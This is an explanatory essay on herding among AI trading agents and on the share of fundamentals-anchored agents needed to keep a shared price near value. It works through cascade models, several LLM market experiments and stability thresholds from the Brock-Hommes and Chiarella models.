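# How Many Fact-Anchored Agents Does It Take to Stabilize a Herding AI Population?

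## The question and the terms it needs

Herding means acting on what others are doing instead of what one knows. AI agents are programs that make decisions and carry them out without a person approving each step. They can herd on any signal that they all watch and can all move, such as a market price or the running consensus in a group discussion. If enough agents copy the signal's movements, it drifts away from the facts. Agents that check the facts and act on them pull it back. The question is how many of these fact-checking agents a population needs to keep the signal close to the facts.

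Economists have long argued over a version of this question. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) opens with a 1936 passage in which John Maynard Keynes grants that some skilled investors buy on long-term value. He adds that it makes "a vast difference" to a market whether they "predominate", but he gives no figure for what counts as predominating.

### A stock worth $100 that sells for $130

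In a hypothetical market, 100 agents trade one stock. The company's accounts and expected dividends support a value of $100 a share, but the price is $130, up from $127 in the previous round. Seventy of the agents are buying because the price rose, twenty trade on rumours and hunches, and ten have read the accounts.

The shared signal here is the price, which every agent sees and every order moves. The $100 is the fundamental value, what the asset is worth given its future payments. The gap is value minus price, or minus $30. The ten who read the accounts are anchored agents, who act on the gap by buying when the price is below value and selling when it is above. Finance writers call them fundamentalists or value investors. The seventy are trend followers, who expect the recent movement to continue. Kurth, Majewski and Bouchaud (2025), in *Revisiting the Excess Volatility Puzzle Through the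 Lens of the Chiarella Model*, fit a model with the same three groups to about two centuries of stock, bond, commodity and currency prices, and describe the result as a tug-of-war between trend followers and fundamentalists.

The remaining twenty are noise traders, a term that researchers define differently. Kurth and colleagues use it for anyone whose orders follow neither value nor trend, and they treat those orders as random. In *Noise*, Black (1986) uses it for someone who trades on noise as if it were information. Black's definition is more useful for AI agents. Under it, a noise trader acts on a belief about value that the facts do not support.

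The effect on the price then depends largely on whether noise traders hold the same belief. If ten of the twenty buy 5 shares each on one rumour and ten sell 5 each on another, their orders cancel and the price is the same as it would be with no noise traders. If all twenty have read the same false report, they buy 100 shares between them. *The Stock Market and Investment*, a Brookings paper, points out that mistaken beliefs must be correlated across traders to affect prices. In De Long and colleagues' model, the noise traders are all wrong in the same direction at the same time.

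### Positive and negative feedback

A simple calculation shows how the groups work against each other. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of trading agents built on large language models, where the price moves in proportion to the average order per agent. This example uses the same rule and assumes that one share of net buying per agent raises the price by $1. It also assumes that trend followers' orders grow in proportion to the last price rise, that the $3 rise from $127 leads each of them to buy 5 shares, and that the noise traders' orders cancel out.

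With no anchored agents trading, the seventy trend followers buy 350 shares, or 3.5 per agent across the whole population, and the price rises to $133.50. This rise is larger than the last, so the next orders are larger too, and the price rises to $137.58. This is positive feedback, in which buying raises the price and the rise prompts more buying.

When the ten anchored agents trade, each sells one share for every dollar of overpricing. At $130 they sell 30 shares each, 300 in all, and the price rises by only 50 cents. The trend followers then have little to extrapolate, the anchored agents sell slightly more than before, and the price drops to $128.03 in the next round. The anchored agents' selling provides negative feedback that grows with the error. Black thought real markets worked this way, with informed traders coming in greater numbers and taking larger positions the further a price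 strays from value.

As the price falls back toward value, the trend followers see the decline and sell. Under the same rules, the price passes through $101.80 and reaches about $88 in the sixth round. The anchored agents ended the boom, but the trend followers then turned the correction into a slump. *Market force, ecology, and evolution* makes the general point that value investing does not necessarily cause prices to track values, and that combined with trend following it can produce cycles of boom and bust.

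Experimenters use the terms positive and negative feedback differently, to describe the market itself. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) uses language models to recreate laboratory markets in which six participants forecast a price and their average forecast determines it. In the positive-feedback version, which resembles a stock market, an average forecast of 70 produces a price of about 69.5, so the forecasts look right. In the negative-feedback version, which resembles a crop market where farmers who expect high prices plant more, the same forecast produces a price of about 50.5. Both markets have an equilibrium price of 60. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models of early 2024, reached it quickly in the crop-like market, with some oscillation, and only slowly in the stock-like one. Herding is a problem for stock-like markets, where the price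 appears to confirm a shared mistake and any negative feedback has to come from the agents.

### Three meanings of "stabilize"

The claim that ten anchored agents stabilize the price could mean that the price returns to $100 after a small push, that its average distance from $100 stays small, or that large bubbles become rare. These meanings are easy to confuse, but a population can do well on one and badly on another.

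Suppose there are no trend followers, and the twenty noise traders share an optimistic belief, so their buying adds $3 to the price every round. The ten anchored agents, trading as before, remove a tenth of the gap between the price and $100 every round. At $130 the two effects cancel out. If the noise traders stopped, the price would fall to $127, then to $124.30, and so on toward $100. This market therefore recovers from pushes, but its price stays $30 too high for as long as the belief lasts.

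A price can also stay fairly close to value without ever settling there. Suppose the price of an asset worth $100 swings between $95 and $105 forever. Even if the price starts at $100, a small push grows until the swing reaches full size, yet the average error is too modest to call this a bubble. Kurth and colleagues show that the price in their model oscillates around value indefinitely when trend followers are strong enough relative to fundamentalists. Formulas that compare the two groups determine what counts as strong enough. In many of the price histories the researchers studied, the estimated errors cluster on both sides of zero, so the asset was more often overpriced or underpriced than priced about right.

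Averages can also hide large mispricings. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) ran 15 language models through a laboratory asset market. They count a bubble when the price stays above five times fundamental value for at least three periods in a row. For the $100 stock, a price stuck at $130 for 100 rounds has an average error of $30 and no bubble. A price that is exactly right for 97 rounds and stands at $510 for three consecutive rounds has an average error of only $12.30, but it includes a bubble, and anyone who bought at $510 would lose most of their money when the price returned to $100. Saxena and colleagues therefore report average mispricing, peak mispricing and whether a bubble occurred as separate measures. Their average is signed, so a market that was 30% too high half the time and 30% too low the other half would score close to zero. Ross and colleagues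 avoid this by averaging the absolute distance.

The difference between recovering from small pushes and avoiding bubbles matters most in practice, because small pushes are easier to test. *Bifurcation Routes to Volatility Clustering under Evolutionary Learning* (Gaunersdorfer, Hommes and Wagener, 2008) gives the intuition with a model in which traders move toward whichever forecasting rule has done better lately. If trend followers extrapolate only weakly, a price that moves from $100 to $102 soon comes back, because nobody makes much from a $2 rise. During a long climb far from value, trend following has been profitable, so more traders have adopted it and their buying pushes the price up further. The climb ends only when the price looks so far out of line that trend followers stop trusting their charts. The same population can therefore have both a calm state near the true value and a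 lasting cycle of large swings around it, and a big enough shock moves it from one to the other.

The market in *Machine Spirits* has a similar built-in pull. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 and the interest rate is 5%, so it is worth 60. To hold the price at 300, agents have to keep forecasting a higher price, 312, because a dividend of 3 is a poor return on 300. Small errors therefore tend to die out. Some mixed groups of models still produced bubbles, and repeated runs of the same set-up ranged from stable agreement on 60 to repeated bubbles. The claim that bubbles are rare is therefore about their frequency across many runs, and one run without a bubble is weak evidence for it.

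In simulations by Ross and colleagues, the price tracked value more closely on average as language-model traders replaced random ones, but their participation was also, in the paper's words, "amplifying peak instability". Whether the language-model traders stabilized that market therefore depends on which of these results is used to define stability.

Even after we settle what "efficient" means, we have to decide how far the price can be from value. Black proposed calling a market efficient if the price is between half and twice the value, and guessed that almost all markets pass this test at least 90% of the time. The stock at $130 passes easily, but a pension fund that had just bought it at that price might want a stricter standard.

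### Headcount and weight

The anchored share, written *n*, is the fraction of agents that are anchored, so ten anchored agents in a hundred gives *n* = 0.1. Prices respond to orders, and agents differ in how much they order, so this share can be badly misleading even though it is the obvious thing to ask about.

If the ten anchored agents in the earlier case with trend followers have so little capital that each can sell only a fifth of a share per dollar of overpricing, they sell 60 shares in the first round instead of 300. The price goes to $132.90 and is above $140 three rounds later, even though the number of anchored agents hasn't changed. If the ten instead own 60% of all the capital, each has 13.5 times as much money as any of the other ninety. If they are willing to use it, their share of the headcount is a poor guide to their influence.

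Agents with the same amount of money can differ in how willing they are to trade. Ross and colleagues measure this willingness as gap sensitivity, λ, the amount an agent trades per unit of gap. Across the three models they compared, λ ranged from about 1.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to about 1.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. When a single model made up the whole population, Gemini kept the price closer to value than Claude did, with an average error of about 1.33 against 2.10, even though Gemini was the weaker model by a standard measure of general ability.

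Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, treat a trading strategy like a biological species and measure its population by the wealth invested in it, not by the number of agents using it. Their model has one fund each for value investing, trend following and noise trading, so everything that happens comes from shifts in wealth. Over 200 simulated years, the market is mostly calm, with occasional bursts of volatility. Volatility and pricing errors are lower when the value investor has more wealth and higher when the trend follower has more. The worst episodes come when the value investor has just lost heavily and the trend follower is rich.

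Borrowing can also raise an investor's weight above its share of wealth. The value investor in that model may take on eight times the leverage of the other two. Near the model's equilibrium, it owns about 34% of the wealth but has roughly 80% of the potential buying power, so saying that "a third of the market is anchored" would be misleading.

Laboratory markets mostly avoid the issue by design. In *Machine Spirits*, each of the six forecasts counts for one sixth of the average, so an agent's share of the headcount equals its share of the weight. Such results carry over to a deployment only if its agents also have roughly equal influence.

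### Why markets, and where the comparison weakens

Markets are a good place to study this because researchers can measure the error. In a laboratory market, the experimenter sets the dividend and the interest rate, so the true value is known exactly. The price can also be wrong by any amount, such as 2% or 200%, so researchers can see a population getting worse well before it fails outright. Ross and colleagues call markets a "uniquely tractable testbed" for much the same reasons, and they leave open whether their findings hold in other domains.

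The truth is known partly because the setting is a laboratory. Black observed that nobody can see the value of a real company, so traders can never be sure whether they are acting on information or on noise. An "anchored" agent in a real market is therefore anchored to an estimate. Baumann and Janischewski (2025), in *What are Asset Price Bubbles?*, sorted 122 papers by how they define a bubble. Most measured the price against a fundamental value, though they did not all mean the same thing by that term, and some papers looked only for a boom followed by a bust.

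The comparison is even weaker outside markets. Ross and colleagues sketch an application to medical billing, where hospitals' AI agents write claims and insurers' AI agents audit them. The shared signal is the general level of billing, and the truth is the level that the care delivered would justify. No exchange publishes that justified level. Neither side earns anything for moving billing toward it as such, because hospitals gain when billing rises and insurers gain when it falls.

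That missing profit matters because a classic argument for leaving markets alone depends on it. In Milton Friedman's 1953 version, which De Long and colleagues summarize and dispute, traders who push prices away from value must on average buy high and sell low, so they lose money to better-informed traders and eventually disappear. If this were right, a market would give its anchored agents more weight without anyone planning it. A group of agents arguing toward a shared answer has no such mechanism, because an agent that follows the crowd into a mistake loses nothing and has just as much say in the next round.

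The lack of a price also helps anchored agents. An anchored trader who sells at $130 loses money if the price rises to $140, and may have to give up before being proved right. An agent in a discussion loses almost nothing by continuing to repeat a correct fact to a group that will not listen. Market models may therefore make anchored agents look weaker than they would be in a discussion, at least where lack of money is what would stop them.

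## Four kinds of herding, and which of them AI agents show

People use the word "herding" for four behaviors that look the same in a list of trades. If fifty AI agents all buy the same stock on the same morning, they may have reasoned that the earlier buyers probably knew something, followed a rising price, or gone along with the majority. They may also have all read the same press release, in which case they would have bought even without seeing each other's orders. It matters which kind of herding AI agents are prone to, because a single published fact can stop one kind and have no effect on another.

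### Rational imitation

An informational cascade occurs when an agent has seen enough of what others did that its best choice is to copy them, whatever its own information. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) described and named the effect in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*. Abhijit Banerjee published a model of the same effect that year, in which a line of rational agents ignore their own information and copy others.

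Herding takes very little to start. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $0 or $100, and anyone can buy or sell one at a fixed price of $50. Agents act one at a time. Each sees what the earlier agents did and also gets a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70% of the time.

The first agent gets a good signal, puts the chance of $100 at 70%, and buys. The second agent infers from this that the first signal was good. If its own signal is bad, the two cancel out and the chance returns to 50%. Assume that agents follow their own signal in a tie. The second agent would then sell. Suppose instead that its signal is good, so it buys.

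The third agent knows the first two signals were good, but its own is bad. Each good signal multiplies the odds of $100 by 7/3, and each bad one multiplies them by 3/7. The odds are therefore 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, which is a 70% chance. The share is worth $70 on average and costs $50, so the third agent buys against its own signal. It would also have bought with a good signal, which would have raised the chance to 93%.

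Since the third agent would have bought either way, the fourth agent learns nothing from its purchase. Every later agent is in the same position as the third, so the hundredth sees 99 purchases but only two signals' worth of evidence. The cascade settles on the wrong answer about 15.5% of the time, because two misleading signals in a row have a 9% chance, two correct ones have a 49% chance, and the process starts again if the two disagree. If the hundred agents had pooled their signals and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than once in ten thousand times.

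A cascade rests on little evidence, so little evidence is needed to end it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) lists this fragility among the theory's main results. Suppose that after ninety purchases an anchored agent publishes a report that points to $0. Everyone can check that such reports are right 70% of the time, the same as a private signal. The chance of $100 falls from 84% to 70%, so the next agent with a bad signal is back at 50% and sells. From then on, agents' choices reveal their signals again. A fact that settles the question would end the cascade at once and lead agents to the right choice.

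The anchored agent has to publish what it knows. If it only sells, the others see one sale after ninety purchases and can't tell whether the seller had better information or made a mistake.

A price that responds to trades can prevent the cascade. If a dealer raises the price to $84.48, the value implied by the first two purchases, the third agent still values the share at $70 and now sells. Rational imitation is therefore mostly a danger where copying doesn't move a price, as in a discussion or a product ranking, or where the price adjusts too slowly.

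### Trends, majorities and common causes

Trend following is different because it needs no view about what other agents know. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, distinguishes herding, in which traders set aside private information to follow the market, from momentum, which concerns only past prices.

A published fact doesn't directly affect what a trend follower does. The seventy trend followers in the $130 market would buy after a $3 rise even with proof that the stock was worth $100, because their rule doesn't use the stock's value. The fact can still end the trend if it leads enough other agents to sell and their selling turns the price, but an anchored agent needs money or shares to take part in that selling.

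Conformity means giving a visible majority more weight than its choices deserve as evidence. If the hundredth agent is a conformist, it treats the 99 purchases in the cascade as 99 signals instead of the two a rational agent would count, so the report that would have ended the cascade may have little effect on its decision.

Conformity and rational imitation are hard to tell apart from behavior alone. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) includes an investment task in which a language model gets a signal that is right 70% of the time. The model then sees the decisions of one to three analysts, who are also right 70% of the time. If two analysts both contradict the signal, the model is in the third agent's position and should switch. If the only analyst contradicts it, the evidence is tied, and a model that sides with the analyst every time is conforming.

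An anchored agent can counter conformity mainly by dissenting visibly, and the effect depends on how strongly the other agents conform, which researchers have measured in discussion groups. The number of dissenters or supporters an agent sees can matter a great deal. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), AI agents on simulated social networks decide whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they follow have shared it. Measurements on a single agent were enough to predict whether a post would spread through the network and how many initial sharers it needed. Predictions failed when they ignored how many sharers an agent could see.

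Agents can also act alike without copying each other. Hansen and Lee mention an older term, "spurious herding", for traders who act alike because their private information happens to coincide. AI agents may also act alike because their underlying models are similar. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) warns that such agents may respond in the same way to similar prompts or market signals, and so destabilize a market without coordinating.

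*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) separates shared taste from copying with a design that sociologists first used to study music downloads. Some agents choose items from a catalogue independently. Others choose in sequence and see how many earlier agents recommended each item. The researchers run several of these sequences, each from scratch. If the independent agents already agree, they share a taste. If separate sequences of the same model settle on different favourites, early choices have probably steered the later ones. The paper concludes that these systems are vulnerable to herding and runaway cascades.

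Hiding agents' choices from each other would not stop them from acting alike because of a common cause. An anchored agent can correct the shared input, for instance by exposing a false report, or it can trade against the resulting orders. But if the fault is in the model, an anchored agent built on that model may have the same fault. Parallel action also isn't always a fault. Fifty agents that read accurate accounts and all buy an underpriced stock are doing what anchored agents should do.

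### The Federal Reserve experiment

Hansen and Lee tested for rational imitation by repeating a human experiment. Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino published the original in 2009. In it, 32 finance professionals in London traded in groups of eight an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader had private signals that were right 70% of the time, could trade once per round, and then received the difference between the price and the true value. Before each trade, everyone stated what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one. The experimenters could therefore see directly when someone was ignoring the signal, for example by choosing to buy in both cases.

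Hansen and Lee gave closely matching instructions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro, all models from 2024 and early 2025. They used three pricing rules:

| How the price responds to trades | Models that followed both signals | Professionals who did | Decisions where herding would have paid the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | 61% | 46% | 0% |
| Too slowly | 97% | 51% | 37% |
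| Not at all | over 99% | not in the 2009 study | 38% |

The models never followed the herd under any of these rules, even where it would have been profitable. The professionals didn't herd much either, so the difference between models and people is smaller than it looks. With the slow price, the professionals followed the crowd in only about 6% of decisions, according to a later version of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026). In many of their other departures, they declined to trade or traded against the crowd. This fits a wider pattern. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites Georg Weizsäcker's 2010 review of such experiments, which found that people follow their private information more often than is good for them.

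The models acted independently largely because they failed to use the evidence from earlier trades. In one round, earlier agents had bought four times and sold once, and the slow-moving price stood at 61.77. Claude 3.7 calculated that the asset was worth 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, so it would buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one. Those values are right for an agent that has seen no trades. Given the trades, the asset was worth 96 with a good signal and 83 with a bad one, so buying was the better choice either way.

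The same mistake can make an agent trade against the crowd. After four sales in a row had pushed the price down to 15.52, two agents chose to buy regardless of their signal, and one said the asset was worth 30 even with a bad signal. With the fully responsive price, the models traded in one direction regardless of their signal in 9% of decisions, and all of those trades were against the market.

An agent like this resembles an anchored agent and would do some of the same good in a mistaken cascade. But it relies on one noisy signal rather than a verified fact, so it will keep buying as the price falls even when everyone else has correctly concluded that the asset is worthless.

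Hansen and Lee also report that the models can learn to herd when guided to maximize profit, though the guidance amounted to direct instruction. Whenever herding was profitable, the researchers told the agent that it was "optimal to follow the herd" and that it should buy, or sell, regardless of the signal. With the slow price, the agents then herded profitably in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experimental currency. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 took most of their opportunities to herd, and Nova Pro took none.

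Asking agents to seek profit had no comparable effect. When Hansen and Lee told agents to act as a robo-advisor, or as a rational agent who uses all available information to maximize its payoff, the results stayed close to the original ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some models will herd when instructed to, but weak evidence that a profit motive makes them herd. A trading firm that trained a model on profits might still produce herding without asking for it, but this experiment didn't train any models.

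One variation produced the other kinds of herding by accident. The original signals were white for good and blue for bad. When Hansen and Lee changed them to red for good and green for bad, the Claude 3.5 agents got every decision backwards, selling on good news and buying on bad. They all made the same error because they were the same model, not because they were copying each other. Claude 3.7 did not make this error. A Llama 3 agent bought at 99 despite a bad signal, citing the rising price and the previous purchases.

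### Markets where agents can resell

The Federal Reserve design gives agents little reason to follow trends, because each agent trades once and its earnings depend on the true value. A rising price would be a better reason to buy if the agent could sell to someone else later.

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a market of this sort. Twenty copies of one model each start with 100 units of cash and four shares, and trade for 30 periods. Each period, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. The experimenters buy back every share for 14 at the end. The average dividend of 0.7 divided by the interest rate of 0.05 is also 14, so the fundamental value stays the same throughout.

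The square root of the mean squared errors that Henning and colleagues report gives the price's typical distance from value. That distance was about 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 for GPT-4o, 4.2 for Grok-2 and 5.1 for GPT-3.5. For the average price in nineteen markets of human traders, it was about 21. Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash. With GPT-3.5 the price kept rising, and with Gemini 1.5 Pro it spent a long time below 14, which the researchers had not seen to that extent in their human markets.

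They then ran three mixed markets, each with four agents from each of the six models. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, and the other had a noticeable bubble, though a smaller one than people typically produce. If we count the Claude and GPT-4o agents as anchored, because they priced the asset well on their own, a third of the population was enough to prevent a noticeable bubble in two runs but not in the other. Three runs are too few to estimate how often that happens, but they show that the same mix of models can give different results.

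Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran nearly the same market with 14 models over 20 periods. They spelled out the arithmetic in the prompt and told every agent that the stock was always worth exactly 14. The typical error was below 0.6 for six of the models and almost zero for DeepSeek V3, but it was more than 10 for GPT-4o Mini and 10.7 for Llama 3.1 70B. A price that stayed 10.7 too high would be about 25. That is well short of the fivefold overpricing that counts as a bubble in *Machine Spirits*, but it is a large error when every agent has been told the correct value.

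The agents' forecasts suggest that they follow trends. Ouyang and Sui asked each agent to predict future prices and found that when the latest one-period return was 10 percentage points higher, forecasts of the return over the next ten periods were about 4 percentage points higher. Agents who expected higher returns were also more likely to buy. They report this extrapolation across the whole range of models, including those that priced the stock well. The finding is less certain for those models, because an agent has little trend to follow when the price hardly moves.

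This is close to a direct test of whether one verified public fact stops a trend. Every agent had the fact, and it was enough for some models but far from enough for others. Ouyang and Sui reduced the mispricing with prompts that discouraged particular habits, so telling agents how to use the fact may do more than the fact alone.

Other markets mixed two models, with twelve agents of each. Adding DeepSeek V3 to GPT-4o Mini brought the price much closer to value than it was with GPT-4o Mini alone. In some other pairings, the price was about as far from value as in a market of only the worse model. A model that holds the price at 14 among copies of itself may never have faced a rising price, so its record there doesn't show that it will keep selling when other agents push the price up.

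### Agents with assigned strategies

Lopez-Lira assigned each agent a strategy instead of letting it choose. He prompted GPT-4o to act as a value investor, a momentum trader, a market maker who offers to both buy and sell, or one of several other types, and varied the price from a tenth of fundamental value to three and a half times it. The value investors mostly bought below value and sold above it, as instructed. The momentum traders gave less weight to value and more to recent price movements. Agents kept to their assigned strategies even when this lost them money.

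This persistence is mostly useful to anyone who wants anchored agents. A human fund manager who keeps losing money on a correct valuation may give up or lose the job, while these agents carried on. But agents with bad instructions are just as persistent. A momentum trader that follows its prompt whatever happens won't learn from a crash, so a population may keep its trend followers until their money runs out.

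Lopez-Lira also ran markets in which the stock was worth $28. A price that started at $14 rose toward that value, but one that started at $56 was still far too high after 15 rounds, and many agents' own estimates of value had stayed high too. The eight agents were two with no special strategy, two optimists, two market makers and two speculators. None was told to follow trends, so a price can stay wrong without trend followers. But the result doesn't show that anchored agents can't correct overpricing, because none of the eight was told to be a value investor and two were told to be optimistic.

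The result may also vary between runs. Lopez-Lira prints a sample prompt for a speculator in a market that also opened at $56. The price history in that prompt shows a fall to $28 in the first round of trading.

### Why the findings differ

These studies seem to disagree about whether AI agents herd, largely because their experiments could detect different kinds of herding.

Agents in the Federal Reserve experiment have private signals and can't resell, so it tests rational imitation well but trend following poorly. In the markets with a value of 14, everyone has the same information about the asset, so a bubble can't be an informational cascade of the kind in the worked example, where agents ignore their private signals. An agent could easily do well in the experiment by neglecting other agents' trades and badly in the markets by extrapolating the price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7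 Sonnet may be examples. They never followed the herd in Hansen and Lee's main experiment, yet their typical errors in Ouyang and Sui's markets were 4.3 and 5.2.

The choice of model explains much of the rest. Llama 3.1 70B had the worst mispricing of the 14 models Ouyang and Sui tested, while the newer Llama 3.3 70B had almost none. The typical error was 7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. All of these models are old by late 2026 standards, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a model today, but the differences are large enough that a result for one model is little help in predicting how its successor will behave.

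The same model can behave differently in two similar experiments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's typical error was 0.7 in Henning and colleagues' market and 4.3 in Ouyang and Sui's, while GPT-4o's was 0.9 in the first and 5.3 in the second. The two markets had the same value, dividends and interest rate, but different prompts and numbers of periods. Chance may also have played a part, since bubbles can appear in some runs and not in others. Hansen and Lee mention a study by Muntoni (2025) in which AI agents produced steadier and more accurate prices than people, but only under some prompts and settings.

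Agents don't always stay anchored when the truth is easy to work out. The difficulty of the calculation explains part of the Federal Reserve results, where the agents did the easy step, 70 or 30, and skipped the harder one that used other agents' trades. It can't explain Ouyang and Sui's results, because their agents didn't have to calculate anything. An agent can know that a stock is worth 14, expect it to trade at 20, and buy at 17. Checking whether agents sell when the price is too high, and how much, is therefore a better way to count the anchored ones than asking them what the asset is worth.

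## The anchored share at which a price stops running away

Brock and Hommes (1998), in *Heterogeneous beliefs and routes to chaos in a simple asset pricing model*, modeled a market whose agents all know a stock's fundamental value and disagree only about where its price will go next. In the full model, agents switch forecasting rules as profits change, but if the share of agents using each rule stays fixed, the minimum anchored share can be derived in a few lines.

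### A threshold from forecasts alone

Each agent can hold cash, which pays interest, or the stock, which pays dividends. The more it expects the stock to beat cash, the more shares it wants. *Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Hommes, 2005) shows that when buying and selling have to balance, today's price plus interest equals the average forecast of tomorrow's price plus dividend.

Let x be the price minus fundamental value, which is the gap with its sign reversed, and let R be one plus the interest rate. Anchored agents expect x to be 0. Trend followers expect it to be g times the last x they saw, where g is the trend factor. With an anchored share *n*, the balance becomes

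R · x(t) = *n* · 0 + (1 − *n*) · g · x(t−1)

Each period therefore multiplies x by (1 − *n*)g/R. The price returns to value only if this multiplier is below 1, which means

*n* > 1 − R/g

With interest at 5%, trend factors of 1.2, 1.5 and 2 require anchored shares of about 13%, 30% and 48%.

Suppose the $100 stock trades at $110 and g is 1.5. With 20% of agents anchored, the price rises to $111.43, then $113.06, then $114.93, and it keeps accelerating. With 40% anchored, it falls to $108.57, then $107.35, then $106.30. With exactly 30% anchored, it stays at $110.

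If g is below R, the price returns to value even without anchored agents, because agents have no reason to hold an overpriced stock that they expect to return less than cash. But interest does little to stabilize the price when agents trade every few minutes, because R is then very close to 1. In that case, the three requirements become 17%, 33% and 50%.

In Brock and Hommes' market, the anchored share needed to stabilize the price is one half only when g is twice R. A group with mild expectations needs a large majority to move the price, while a group with extreme expectations can move it as a minority. The threshold is one half in some other models, such as those reviewed in De Martino and Marsili's *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*, where the majority group's expectations come true.

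The formula assumes that all agents order the same number of shares for the same expected profit. If anchored agents order *w* times as many as trend followers, the condition becomes *n*/(1 − *n*) > (g − R)/(*w*R). For g = 1.5, anchored agents have to make up 68% of the population instead of 30% if they order a fifth as many shares as trend followers. If they order five times as many, 8% is enough.

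A population just above the threshold corrects errors very slowly. For g = 1.5, a market with an anchored share of 31% takes about 48 periods to halve a price deviation, while a market with a share of 65% takes one. At 5% interest a period is roughly a year, so the 31% market would take about 48 years to halve the deviation, which is too slow to be useful.

The price may also settle at the wrong level. Hommes lets agents add a constant bias to their forecasts. If the trend followers in the $100 market add $5 to every forecast, the price settles $20 too high with a 40% anchored share and $3.33 too high with a 65% share.

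*Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (2026), which restates the model, notes that agents can also have a negative trend factor. These contrarians expect an overpriced stock to become underpriced, so they sell even more than anchored agents do, and a few of them can make up for a shortage of anchored agents. In a market with 20% anchored agents and 80% trend followers at g = 1.5, turning an eighth of the trend followers into anchored agents only stops the deviation from growing. Turning the same trend followers into contrarians with a factor of −1 makes it shrink by about a tenth each period.

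### Trend followers with a memory

Trend followers in this market look at one past price, and nothing limits how much they buy. Economists have modelled more realistic contests between the two groups since the 1970s, and Baumann and Janischewski list whether fundamentalists can stabilize markets among the questions this work addresses. Carl Chiarella's 1992 model gives trend followers a memory and a limit on their orders. Kurth and colleagues revised it into three equations. Several of their letters already have other meanings here, so the equations below use new ones:

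change in P = K(V − P) + B · tanh(cM) + drift + noise trades

change in M = α(change in P − drift − M)

change in V = drift + news

P and V are the logarithms of price and value, so V − P is roughly the percentage gap between them. Time is in months.

In the price equation, K(V − P) is the effect of the anchored agents, who trade in proportion to the gap V − P. The next term is the effect of the trend followers, who act on a trend signal M. The function tanh is nearly a straight line for weak signals and levels off at 1 for strong ones, so trend followers can't move the price faster than B per month, however strong the trend. This limit reflects the point at which they run out of money or nerve.

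In the second equation, M is a weighted average of past price changes. The rate α determines how quickly old changes lose their weight, and α = 1/7 corresponds to a memory of about seven months. In the third equation, value grows steadily and jumps with news.

Drift appears in all three equations so that ordinary growth doesn't count as a trend. An earlier version, in *Co-existence of Trend and Value in Financial Markets* (Majewski, Ciliberti and Bouchaud, 2018), had drift only in the value equation. Kurth and colleagues point out that price and value could then move apart just because the economy grew.

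Without noise and news, the price settles at value if

K > α(F − 1)

where F is B times c, the strength of trend following for weak trends. If the price has been rising by 1% a month, trend followers' buying adds F% a month. When F is below 1, their buying is weaker than the trend that prompted it, so the trend fades by itself. When F is above 1, the trend feeds itself, and the anchored agents have to pull hard enough to stop it. They have to pull harder if α is large, because trend followers with short memories react to a new movement sooner.

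This condition compares forces and doesn't mention headcount. Getting a share from it takes a further step that is not in Kurth and colleagues' paper. Suppose each side's force is proportional to its share of the population. Let k be the value K would have if every agent were anchored, and T the value F would have if every agent followed trends. Then K = *n*k and F = (1 − *n*)T. Substituting these and solving for *n* gives a threshold of

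*n*\* = α(T − 1)/(k + αT)

Kurth and colleagues illustrate an unstable market with α = 1/7 and F = 6.5. If T is 6.5, the required share depends heavily on how strongly the anchored agents trade:

| Anchored strength k | Part of a gap they would close in a month on their own | Required share if they replace trend followers | Required share if they join them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 80% | 94% |
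| 0.5 | 39% | 55% | 61% |
| 2 | 86% | 27% | 28% |

The last column applies when anchored agents are added to a market without removing any trend followers, and the price responds to total orders. A hundred trend followers then exert their full force of 6.5 no matter how many anchored agents are added. Keeping the price from running away takes about 1,570 anchored agents at k = 0.05 and about 40 at k = 2.

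Weaker trend following lowers all these numbers. With T = 2, the requirements in the third column fall to about 43%, 18% and 6%. If anchored agents barely trade, so that k is close to zero, they help only because each one takes the place of a trend follower. The formula then becomes 1 − 1/T, which is 85% at T = 6.5. This is the same as Brock and Hommes' threshold with no interest, with T in place of g.

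### The cycle below the threshold

In Brock and Hommes' market with fixed shares, the price moves away from value without limit when the anchored share is below the threshold. Chiarella's market limits trend followers' orders, so the price cycles instead.

Suppose the price is above value and rising, with trend followers buying at close to their maximum rate. The anchored agents sell more as the error grows, which slows the rise. This weakens the trend signal, so trend followers buy less, and the price starts to fall. Soon the signal turns negative and trend followers sell too. As in the $130 market, their selling pushes the price below value, and it keeps falling until the anchored agents' buying slows it. Then the same thing happens in the other direction.

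During the cycle, the price can't move further from value than B/K, the error at which anchored selling would match the trend followers' maximum buying. Doubling K, the anchored agents' pull, halves this limit. Anchored agents that are too weak to stop the cycle may therefore still limit its size.

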